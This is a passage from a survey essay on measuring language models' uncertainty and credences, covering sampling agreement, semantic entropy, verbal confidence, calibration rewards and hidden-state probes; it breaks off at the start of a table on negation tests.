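*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes a simpler option, which is to use a pretrained model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version without changing either model's parameters. This may produce useful estimates, but the pretrained model's probabilities aren't necessarily the post-trained model's credences. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% during training, so a confidence estimate that was right for the starting model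 could easily be wrong for the trained one.

Even a perfect reconstruction would give us the average reward for a group of questions that the network treats alike. That average is a fact about the training, and the network might not represent it anywhere. To do well under right-or-wrong grading, a policy only has to pick the answer most likely to be right, which it can do without estimating how likely that is. Doing well under the thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose requires more. If a model answers a question at a threshold of 0.75 but declines it at 0.9, and makes such choices correctly across many unfamiliar questions, it must be using something that varies with its chance of being right. But training with these thresholds might give the model an internal estimate it previously lacked, so success afterward wouldn't show that the original model had one.

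## Uncertainty about the answer and questions with several good answers

Sampling agreement is the share of a model's repeated answers to a question that mean the same thing. It is an appealing measure of credence because the model answers in its own words and the experimenter needs no access to the network. A model that gives the same year every time it is asked when someone was born seems sure of the date, and one that gives a different year each time seems to be guessing. But answers can also vary because a question has several good answers. Suppose that over many runs a model answers "Name a French city" with five cities equally often, and "In what year was this obscure person born?" with five years equally often. Agreement is 0.2 in both cases, but only the variation in years suggests that the model doesn't know the answer.

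Researchers often summarise the spread of answers by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of runs that give answer $i$. Entropy is 0 when all the answers agree and $\ln n$ when they spread evenly over $n$ answers, so both questions have an entropy of $\ln 5$, or about 1.61.

The 0.2 for "1912" could be a credence, because "She was born in 1912" is true or false and rules out the other years. The 0.2 for "Lyon" doesn't correspond to a credence in any obvious proposition about Lyon, since the model may be certain that Lyon is a French city and equally certain that the other four are.

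### How sampling settings change agreement

Even when a question has one right answer, how often a model's sampled answers agree depends on how the experimenter samples. Suppose a model gives the answers 1912, 1913, 1914 and 1915 probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the experimenter uses top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.3, only 1912 remains, so every sampled answer is 1912. Keeling and Street therefore extend their objection about temperature to the sampling method.

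If the experimenter keeps the training temperature and sets the top-p threshold to 1, which excludes no tokens, the sampler draws each answer at random, weighted by the model's own probabilities.

This makes agreement a fair estimate of the model's output distribution, but we still lack a mechanism that would make that distribution match the model's credences.

For base models, the log loss provides part of one, because on quiz-like text it favours giving each answer a probability equal to how often it is right. But this connects agreement to accuracy whether or not the model has a credence, and reward training can break the connection, as in the example of the little-known film.

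### Four reasons why answers vary

| Source of variation | Example | What would settle the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "In what year was this obscure person born?" | Learning the fact |
| Several acceptable answers | "Name a French city" | Nothing, since any of them will do |
| Ambiguous question | "Who directed *Cinderella*?" | Finding out which film the user means |
| Chance | "How will this coin land?" | Tossing the coin |

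Researchers usually call uncertainty that comes from ignorance *epistemic*, and uncertainty that more knowledge wouldn't remove *aleatoric*. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, point out that questions in ordinary language don't fit this division neatly, because the user can remove an ambiguity by clarifying the question. They also note that a model that doesn't know the answer should look it up or abstain, whereas a model that faces an ambiguous question should ask what the user means.

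Chance events are unusual because the spread of a model's answers could match a credence even if the model knows everything relevant. Anyone who knows that a coin is fair should have credence 0.5 in heads before the toss, and a model that predicted heads in half its runs would also have a sampling agreement of 0.5.

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) found no such match. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat prompts such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die" and told them to reply only with the result. They ran each prompt five times and compared the models' token probabilities with the true odds. GPT-4.1 always answered "heads", with a probability that rounds to 1, and always rolled a 4, with an average probability of 0.96. Specifying a fair coin and a fair die lowered these figures only to 0.999 and 0.92. Asking for a random playing card, instead of just a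 playing card, lowered the average probability of the card GPT-4.1 chose from 0.4 to 0.13, which is still about seven times the correct 1 in 52.

Both models could state the correct probabilities in conversation, so GPT-4.1's answers don't show that it is certain that coins land heads. The experiment involved no coin, and the model had to give a result, not predict one. A person calling out the results of imaginary tosses might say "heads" every time and still know that the odds are even. The experiment shows that language models are poor at imitating random devices, and that a question can involve chance without the answers varying.

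The figures for DeepSeek-Chat are harder to interpret. It rolled a 4 in all ten runs, but the average reported probability of that answer was only 0.3 without the word "fair" and 0.59 with it. At those probabilities, ten 4s in a row would happen less than once in a thousand attempts, so the reported probabilities may not be the ones the system used to choose its answers.

### Semantic entropy

A raw count of answers also picks up differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this in three steps:

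1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten in their main tests.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which another language model or a specialised program judges.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups. If the probabilities aren't available, use the share of answers in each group instead.

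If $p(C)$ is the probability of group $C$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_C p(C)\ln p(C)$$

If a model answers "Who directed Fight Club?" ten times, with four answers of "David Fincher", three of "It was Fincher", two of "Fincher directed it" and one of "Quentin Tarantino", the entropy over exact wordings is 1.28. Grouping the answers by meaning gives Fincher a probability of 0.9 and Tarantino 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.33.

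Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one in 79% of comparisons, while an entropy measure that ignored meaning was higher in 69%. The models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and are now old, but later studies still use semantic entropy as a standard method.

The program can group answers incorrectly. For a question about when a television service began, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, so the model looked uncertain even though its answers were compatible.

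Even perfect grouping would remove only differences in wording, so all four sources of variation in the table would remain. Five French cities, for example, would still form five groups. Farquhar and colleagues met this problem when they applied their method to biographies written by GPT-4. If they generated a sentence again, it might describe the person's family one time and profession the next, because the model was uncertain about which fact to mention rather than about the facts themselves. They therefore replaced the open-ended question with specific ones that each have one good answer. They extracted each factual claim, generated questions that it would answer, and sampled answers to those questions.

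Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats consistently, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) criticizes current methods more generally for mostly measuring whether a model's answers are consistent with one another rather than whether they are correct. This matters for catching errors, but it isn't an objection to using agreement as a measure of credence, because people who are confidently wrong also have high credences.

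### What the spread of answers cannot reveal

Could a better formula distinguish the French cities from the birth years? Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that no formula can if it uses only the model's probabilities for its answers. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers, grouped by meaning, and $p^*$ the correct distribution, which may cover several answers. They divide the total uncertainty as follows:

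$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y) = H(p^*) + KL(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ is the aleatoric part. The KL divergence is the epistemic part and measures how far the model's distribution is from the correct one.

If there is only one right answer, $H(p^*)$ is 0 and the epistemic part is $-\ln p$ for that answer. An even spread over five years then shows ignorance, because the right year has a probability of at most 0.2, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 1.61. Low entropy is less conclusive because the model might put most of its probability on the wrong year. However, a model with a low average loss can't do this often.

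If several answers may be right, an even spread over five answers can reflect very different amounts of ignorance. For the cities, the correct distribution might also be even, in which case the epistemic uncertainty is 0. For the years, it is 1.61. The same problem arises for any $p$. The correct distribution might be identical to $p$, or it might put all the probability on the answer that $p$ makes least likely. A formula that takes only $p$ as input must give the same result in both cases.

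An experimenter can tell from the question that many cities would be acceptable answers. But Tomov and colleagues give the example "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" Several drugs are acceptable, and a model might name some from knowledge and others as guesses. The experimenter needs further information to tell which answers are guesses.

### How a second answer can reveal ignorance

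One way to get this information is to find out how much the model would learn from someone else's answer. If an expert says the obscure person was born in 1912, a model that didn't know the birth year should expect a second expert to say 1912 too. If someone names Lyon as a French city, a model that already knows which cities people tend to name learns nothing about what the next person will say. The earlier test with two election reporters used the same reasoning.

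Sampling the model twice in separate runs doesn't show whether it is ignorant or the question has several good answers, because the first answer has no effect on the second in either case. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, instead train a model on questions that each come with two independent answers from the real source, such as two human experts. The model predicts the first answer, then sees it and predicts the second. They compare the model to a student who peeks at a neighbour's paper, which helps only if the student doesn't know the answer.

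To test the trained model on a new question, the experimenter takes one of its own guesses, $y$, and presents it as though an expert had given it. She then measures how much more probable $y$ becomes as the second answer:

$$V(y) = p(y)\,\bigl[p(y \mid \text{first answer was } y) - p(y)\bigr]$$

| Case | Probability of $y$ | Probability after seeing $y$ | $V(y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| French city, with $y$ = "Lyon" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
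| Unknown birth year, with $y$ = "1912" | 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Fair coin, with $y$ = "heads" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.16 |

$V$ measures ignorance because of how a calibrated model has to treat questions that it can't tell apart. Let $q$ be the true probability of answer $y$ on one of these questions. The model's probability for $y$ must be the average of $q$ over the whole group. Since the two answers are independent on each question, the probability that both are $y$ must be the average of $q^2$. Therefore

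$$V(y) = \text{average of } q^2 - (\text{average of } q)^2$$

which is the variance of $q$. It is zero if $q$ is the same for every question in the group, and the model's probability is then correct for each of them. For the unknown coin, $q$ is 0.9 or 0.1, so the variance is 0.41 − 0.25, or 0.16, as in the table.

Johnson and colleagues tested this method on ambiguous images, an artificial language task and a navigation task. They report that it estimated the models' ignorance better than existing methods. In the language and navigation tasks, it could also detect false statements and unsafe actions, although the training data contained no examples of either.

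The method needs special training and a supply of independent pairs of answers, which ordinary language models don't have. It measures ignorance about how the experts will answer, so if every expert shares a misconception and the model has learned what they say, $V$ is zero for the false answer.

An experimenter might try to get the same effect from an ordinary model by putting an answer into the prompt. Tomov and colleagues describe one such method, iterative prompting, which Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024 for questions with several answers. It estimates uncertainty from how much the model's answers change when the prompt contains misleading information. Tomov and colleagues consider its assumptions unrealistic, citing research on how models handle conflicts between a prompt and what they have learned. An ordinary model might repeat "Lyon" simply because the word is in the prompt,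 or avoid it because a second request for a city seems to call for a different one, so the change in its answer would not show what it has learned about France.

### Clarifying the question

Ambiguous questions allow a different approach. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, first generate a set of clarifications and add each in turn to the original question. They then compare the model's answers across the clarified versions. If $p_k$ is the distribution of answers after clarification $k$, and $\bar p$ is the average of the $K$ distributions, then

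$$H(\bar p) = \Bigl[H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)\Bigr] + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

The part in brackets measures how much the answers depend on the clarification, and so how ambiguous the question was. The last term is the uncertainty that remains after clarification.

For "Who directed *Cinderella*?", the clarifications might be "the 2015 film" and "the 2021 film". Suppose the model always names Kenneth Branagh for the 2015 film, but for the 2021 film it names Kay Cannon half the time and someone else the other half. The total entropy is 1.04, of which 0.69 comes from the ambiguity and 0.35 from the model's poor knowledge of the 2021 film.

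"Name a French city" needs no clarification, so the entire 1.61 ends up in the last term. Hou and colleagues treat this term as an estimate of ignorance, which relies on the assumption that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. The method can therefore separate ambiguity from other uncertainty, but it can't distinguish ignorance from a choice among several good answers.

### Tests on questions with several answers

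Tomov and colleagues tested these problems on about 3,000 questions with several right answers. They estimated the correct distribution for each question by counting how often the relevant facts occur in Wikipedia. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", this gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. They measured how well different methods ranked the questions by epistemic uncertainty, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across six models, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on trivia questions with one answer, but only between 0.52 and 0.67 on the two sets with several. Iterative prompting did no better, scoring between 0.53 and 0.66. Among the questions with the most varied correct answers, some methods assigned higher uncertainty when the model's distribution was closer to the correct one.

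These results depend on treating frequencies in Wikipedia as the correct distribution, which is a questionable standard of knowledge. A model that names Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% of the time never makes a mistake, but its epistemic uncertainty by this definition is about 0.89. On a question with one right answer, the same figure would mean the model gave that answer only 41% of the time. Tomov and colleagues found that other ways of counting gave similar distributions, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. Scores may drop partly because models produce some correct answers much more often than others, and not because the methods fail to detect ignorance.

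Goloburda and colleagues avoid this problem by counting any valid answer as correct. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," and one too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 methods on five models and scored how well each method identified bad answers, with 0 for random selection and 1 for perfect selection. Every method did worse on the questions with several answers than on those with one. The average score for semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Stated confidence fell furthest, from 0.61 to 0.26, though it fell little for GPT-4.1. The models were about equally accurate on both kinds of question, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the drop.

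Ambiguity had the opposite effect on the uncertainty scores. The models almost never asked what a vague question meant. They usually settled on one reading and answered consistently, so they appeared more certain than when they answered a clear question wrongly. High agreement among answers to "Who directed *Cinderella*?" could mean only that a model always assumes the user means the 2015 film. The clarification method could still detect the ambiguity, because it compares answers to the clarified questions rather than relying on variation in answers to the original.

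Goloburda and colleagues also cite Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that as the number of valid answers grows, the probability of the most likely one falls, while the total probability of all valid answers stays about the same. This total predicts whether the model will answer correctly better than how consistently it gives any one answer. But to compute the total, the experimenter must already know which answers are valid.

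*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that uncertainty scores predicted errors better when combined with information about whether the question was ambiguous. This held for every model and measure tested, but the prediction models had to be trained on questions already labelled for ambiguity. The result fits the proof by Tomov and colleagues, since the labels supply information that the distribution of answers doesn't contain.

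## Confidence that a model states in words

Asking a model how sure it is avoids one problem with counting its answers, because the question can be about a specific claim. A model asked to name a French city might answer Lyon in only one run in five, but it can still say it is certain that Lyon is a French city. It is unclear, though, what the stated confidence describes when, for example, a model names Keller as the director of a little-known film and adds, "I am 80% sure."

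The sentence may be a *report* of a state in the network that amounts to being 80% confident in Keller. It may instead be a fresh *judgement*, in which the model uses the question and the answer to estimate how often such answers are right. Or it may be an *imitation* of how people talk. People who name a director often add that they are fairly sure, and a network trained on their writing could reproduce the phrase without assessing the answer.

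If the number is a report of an internal state, that state should exist before anyone asks for a number, and changing it should change the number even when the question and answer stay the same. If the number is a judgement based on the visible text, another model of similar ability should be able to make an equally good estimate from that text. If it is an imitation, it should depend more on who seems to be speaking than on whether the answer is likely to be right. Accuracy alone can't show which explanation is correct, because a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, as Stephanie Lin and colleagues warn.

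### What models say when asked

That warning comes from a 2022 study in which Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. Damani and colleagues summarise two later results. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that models tuned on human preferences were better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their output probabilities. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was too high. These results are compatible, because stated confidence can be too high and still be better calibrated than output probabilities.

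Small models nearly always state near-maximum confidence. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven of them 524 trivia questions and told them to give a confidence percentage after each answer. They usually gave 95 or more, and two models never went below 50. If the number stays the same whether the question is easy or hard, it looks more like a habit of speech than a report or a judgement.

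However, the models always output their most probable next token, which can hide differences. If a model gave "95" a probability of 0.9 after one answer and 0.6 after another, with the rest on "60", it would say 95 both times. The models' confidence also varied somewhat between questions, and was lower on average for harder ones. Cacioli used one plain prompt to ask for percentages and leaves open whether a richer one would work better. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found the worst overconfidence where accuracy was low and the token probabilities were spread out, which suggests that the problem also depends on the questions.

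Models also express confidence with words such as "unlikely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give each of eleven such expressions a number from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but usually gave somewhat higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people, so the models came closer to treating the two words as exact opposites.

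A model must know what the words mean to report its confidence, but a good imitator would learn this too. An earlier study by Belem and colleagues, which Petridis and colleagues describe, is more informative. When models interpreted another speaker's expression of confidence, they gave it a higher number if they judged the speaker's statement true. People do this too, but much less. The models' own assessments of the statements evidently influenced the numbers, even though the question was about the speaker's confidence.

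A more direct test for imitation would trace the number to the model's training data. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) proposes retrieving training examples related to the question and answer, and others related to the wording about confidence, then comparing how strongly each group influences the stated confidence. If a model's stated confidence in Keller depended mainly on texts in which people say they are sure of unrelated things, that would be good evidence of imitation.

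### How a model computes its stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the source of stated confidence inside Gemma 3 27B, a model made by Google DeepMind, where they work. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and then instructions to choose a confidence label. It ended with a colon, and the model output the label next. In this kind of network, the hidden state at a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the state at the line break can't reflect the later request for a label.

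The researchers first found the direction in which hidden states differed between answers with high and low stated confidence. When they pushed the state at the line break along this direction, stated confidence rose or fell depending on which way they pushed. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25, whereas the same intervention at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Pushing the state at the token just after the line break had almost no effect.

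Next, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions so that the model could no longer assess the answer. Its confidence fell to the lowest label. Restoring only the original state at the line break recovered some of the lost confidence. Replacing that state with an average, while leaving the answer intact, partly disrupted the model's choice of label.

To test whether the hidden state at the line break held more than a copy of the answer, the researchers swapped it between questions. When they took a question that the model had answered with high confidence and replaced its state with one from a low-confidence question, the model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two high-confidence questions or two low-confidence ones had much less effect.

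Finally, they blocked attention, which lets one token's state draw on those of earlier tokens. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When they blocked the final colon's attention to the question and answer, the digit changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control. When they blocked its attention to the line break, the digit changed in up to 21% of cases. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed the digit in about 20% of cases, and this effect occurred at earlier layers. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model assesses its answer automatically, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when asked. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and, in most of the tests, in a reasoning model.

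The evidence that the model uses a stored assessment is strong, but it doesn't rule out a fresh one. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information travelled through the more than one hundred tokens in between. Those tokens include the request for a label, so the model could also make some new assessment there. The researchers describe stored confidence as the main route, but not necessarily the only one.

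The experiments make the simplest kind of imitation unlikely, because a state that varies with the answer influences the number the model states. A subtler kind remains possible, because the researchers identified the direction from the model's *stated* confidence. The state might therefore represent how sure a writer would sound after giving this answer. The same part of the network also has information about whether the answer is right, but a skilled imitator would need that information too, since people tend to sound surer when they are right.

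The results also suggest that the model judges the answer once it is complete and later reports that judgement. Interventions at the token just before the answer, from which the model produces the answer's first word, had no effect on stated confidence. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence therefore doesn't simply reflect whatever led the model to choose that answer. It was also slightly worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a score of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

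The stored judgement also does not have to be about the answer as the model's own. The researchers supplied the answer as part of the prompt, which produces the same hidden states as if the model had just written it. The model would have judged the same words in the same place the same way if someone else had written them.

### Whether another model could do as well

People can usually tell when they are guessing, while an observer has to infer it. If models have similar access to their own states, a model should predict its own errors better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions were right. The two models did about equally well on Qwen's answers, and about equally well on Llama's. This favours the view that a model's estimate of its own correctness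 is a judgement any model with similar knowledge could make. But the same questions may be hard for two models trained on similar text, and each could then predict the other's errors from its own uncertainty.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared a model's judgement of its own sampling temperature with another model's judgement of it from the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the model did no better than the other one, and a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting. This is weak evidence about confidence because temperature affects only the sampling, and the network has no internal record of the setting.

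*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanations of its own choices helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model may predict itself well without examining its own states, because it may share more learned concepts with itself than with any other model. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

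### Asking for the probability

Wagner and Abend think that asking a model for a probability is the right way to get one, whatever the answer reveals about the model's beliefs. In their coin example, someone who always predicts "heads" gives the most accurate prediction but hides her uncertainty. If she is asked how likely heads is, the best answer, "60%", is accurate and also expresses her uncertainty. They call this second-order prediction, and in the abstract of their International Conference on Machine Learning paper, *Position: Express Your Doubts*, they describe it as "the only theoretically sound method" of obtaining event probabilities. In the full version from May 2026, they more cautiously call it "a theoretically sound" method and make an exception for separately trained probability estimators.

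They accept that models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but attribute this to faults in the models' knowledge or reasoning that further training could correct. They ask the right question, but a base model won't necessarily answer it correctly. After "The probability of heads is", a base model predicts the numbers that people tend to write, so its token probabilities again reflect a mixture of writers, who now give percentages instead of answers. Even an accurate stated probability need not be a credence, because a model could repeat a bookmaker's odds from its prompt, as a person can without believing them.

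Keeling and Street raise a different problem. Because a program samples the reported number from several possible ones, a model with a credence of 0.95 could report it correctly only by luck. They suggest asking the model many times. If most of 100 replies fell between 93% and 97%, with 95% the most common, one could plausibly infer a credence of about 0.95. They think the same may be true of people, whose individual reports are also imprecise.

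The amount of luck varies between models, and an experimenter can measure it. Damani and colleagues had a model assess the same answer several times and found that its stated confidence usually varied little. A more serious difficulty is that repeated reports could agree closely on a number that doesn't match the model's credence. If a small model says 95% after nearly every answer, asking it a hundred times won't show whether its credence is 95%.

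### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can break this habit if it penalises inaccurate confidence in the right way. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model states confidence $q$. The Brier score, a common penalty, is the squared distance between $q$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected penalty is

$$0.6(1-q)^2 + 0.4q^2 = q^2 - 1.2q + 0.6 = (q-0.6)^2 + 0.24$$

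The squared term is never negative, so the penalty is smallest when $q$ is 0.6. Saying 0.9 would raise it from 0.24 to 0.33. A scoring rule that rewards stating the true probability is called proper. The unsquared distance isn't proper. Its expected value is $0.6(1-q) + 0.4q$, or $0.6 - 0.2q$, which is smallest when $q$ is 1, so it would reward exaggeration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that two rewards proposed that year aren't proper and therefore don't necessarily encourage calibration.

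Even a proper rule can have a bad effect if it is the only reward. The model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of 0, and avoid any penalty. Damani and colleagues therefore add a point for a correct answer:

$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q = p$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p)$, which equals $p^2$. This is 0.36 for the answer with a 60% chance and 0 for the deliberate error, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer with accurate confidence. The log loss, although proper, doesn't guarantee this. At 60% it would give an expected reward of about −0.07, so the deliberate error would pay better.

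The researchers trained a second version of Qwen2.5-7B with this reward, on the same 20,000 questions as the overconfident version, which had been rewarded only for correct answers. The new version wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, and finally a number for its confidence. They tested both versions with and without the written analysis.

| Reward | Written analysis | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error on six other question sets |
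|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correct answers only | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correct answers and Brier score | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correct answers and Brier score | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis did, with little loss of accuracy. The improvement partly carried over to other kinds of question, although the average error there was still large, at 0.21. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the new reward lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this approach by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

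### Does training reveal a credence or create one?

The reward favours accurate confidence numbers, whatever the model bases them on. A model that learned to recognise difficult kinds of question would be rewarded as much as one that learned to report an existing state. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict the errors of the version rewarded only for correct answers. On the kind of question used in training, the separate model's calibration error was 0.07, not far above the 0.03 for the model that stated its own confidence.

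Some evidence suggests that training can teach a model to state its confidence using information it already has. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.55 before training, while the best probe of its hidden states reached 0.84. Training on confidence targets raised the score for stated confidence to 0.77. When the experimenter shuffled the targets among the questions, the score was only 0.50, so learning the format of the reply wasn't enough. The successful version was an unplanned second attempt. It also lowered the accuracy of the answers from 57% to 50%, so the training changed more than how the model described its confidence.

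*ConfTuner* trained models to give percentages and found that they could then use "high", "medium" and "low" almost as informatively as the percentages. This suggests that the models had learned something more general than when to output particular numbers, but the training could still have taught them a new skill of judging answers.

What a model learns to express also depends on the target its trainers choose. In the Gemma experiment, the target for each question depended on how many of ten sampled answers were *correct*. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, also sampled ten answers, but chose hedges according to how well the answers *agreed*. For example, "likely" meant agreement between 0.55 and 0.70. They scored how well the hedges matched agreement, with 0.5 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect match. Training raised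 this score from about 0.52 to as much as 0.79. In the model they tested most fully, accuracy fell by no more than 3.6 percentage points.

Suppose a model names Moreau in all ten runs, and Keller is the right answer. The Gemma procedure would train it to say it is 5% confident in Moreau, while Eikema and colleagues' procedure would train it to say it is certain. These can't both be the credence it had before training. Eikema and colleagues define the model's belief as agreement between runs, so their results can't show that agreement is belief. If the trained model's stated confidence predicted which answers the original model would check or abandon, even where it was a poor guide to accuracy, that would be evidence that training had revealed an existing credence.

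## Whether probes read a credence or predict accuracy

A model's stated confidence depends on how it has learned to talk, so some researchers train a probe on its hidden states instead. In the running example, a probe gave 0.91 for the claim that Fincher directed Fight Club. Such a number appeals to those who think credences are internal states, but the experimenter decides what the probe predicts. A number that predicts when a model is right may differ from how confident the model is.

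### How training produces the number

A confidence probe uses the logistic formula from the first section to turn a hidden state into a reading $c_i$ between 0 and 1. To fit its weights and its constant $b$, the experimenter asks the model thousands of questions and labels each answer $y_i = 1$ if it is right and $y_i = 0$ if it is wrong. A program then minimises the log loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[\,y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\,\bigr]$$

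Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, use this method with an added penalty on large weights. At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to $b$ is zero, which means that

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

The average reading on the training questions therefore equals the share of right answers, and would do so even if the experimenter replaced the hidden states with random numbers.

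Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about capital cities and 60 of 100 about film directors, and a probe detects only the topic from the hidden states. The probe outputs 0.9 for every city question and 0.6 for every film question, so it is perfectly calibrated. It also seems fairly good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the share of comparisons between a right and a wrong answer in which the right one gets the higher output, with ties counting as half. Here the topic alone gives an AUROC of 0.70. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.80 for classifiers trained on the hidden states of six models.

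A teacher could predict a student's mistakes in the same way. If he usually gets 60% of fraction problems right, she can give each of his answers a 60% chance of being right, and her forecasts will be calibrated even if he feels certain every time. Likewise, if the model had a credence of 0.95 in each of its answers about directors, a well-trained probe would still output 0.6.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates the problem with a nephew whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The nephew makes accurate forecasts by reversing his uncle's predictions. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's views, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. A probe is like the nephew because training penalises the probe for inaccurate probabilities but doesn't change the language model.

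### Truth, knowledge and spread

Researchers have trained probes to predict at least three different things. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to predict whether a *statement* is true. According to Levinstein and Herrmann, Azaria and Mitchell ran 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as animals and inventions, through a model with 6.7 billion parameters. They trained small neural networks on the hidden states for five subjects and tested them on the sixth, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the subject. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and their probes classified between 69% and 83% of statements correctly on most subjects. Accuracy was higher for cities, partly because two of the sets of statements overlapped.

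Other probes predict whether the model will answer a *question* correctly. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the model itself to predict the probability that it would, which they called P(IK), for "I know". Azizian and colleagues report that the predictions became worse on unfamiliar tasks but still generalised fairly well. P(IK) applies to a question rather than to a claim, as a credence does, so a P(IK) of 0.6 for "Who directed this film?" doesn't indicate which director the model favours.

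Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, predict the *spread* of a model's answers. For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and computed the semantic entropy, which is low when the answers agree in meaning. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, then trained a logistic probe to predict the group from a single hidden state. Once trained, the probe needs no repeated sampling and can work before the model starts answering. A reading of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the entropy is high. It is neither the entropy nor a credence in any answer, and it has the same problem as in the French cities example, where answers vary although the model knows them all.

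These quantities can be far from a credence when the model consistently gives a wrong answer. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that Moreau directed a little-known film and names Moreau in every run, but the director was Keller. A perfect truth probe would output 0 for "Moreau directed it", a perfect P(IK) would be 0, and a perfect entropy probe would output an entropy of 0. None of these values is 0.7, and making the probes more accurate would not bring them closer to it.

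### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether the truth probes had found anything that behaved like belief. They negated statements, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negations were true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. The ranges below cover three layers of LLaMA 30B.

| Statements tested | Science facts | Companies |
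|---|---|---|
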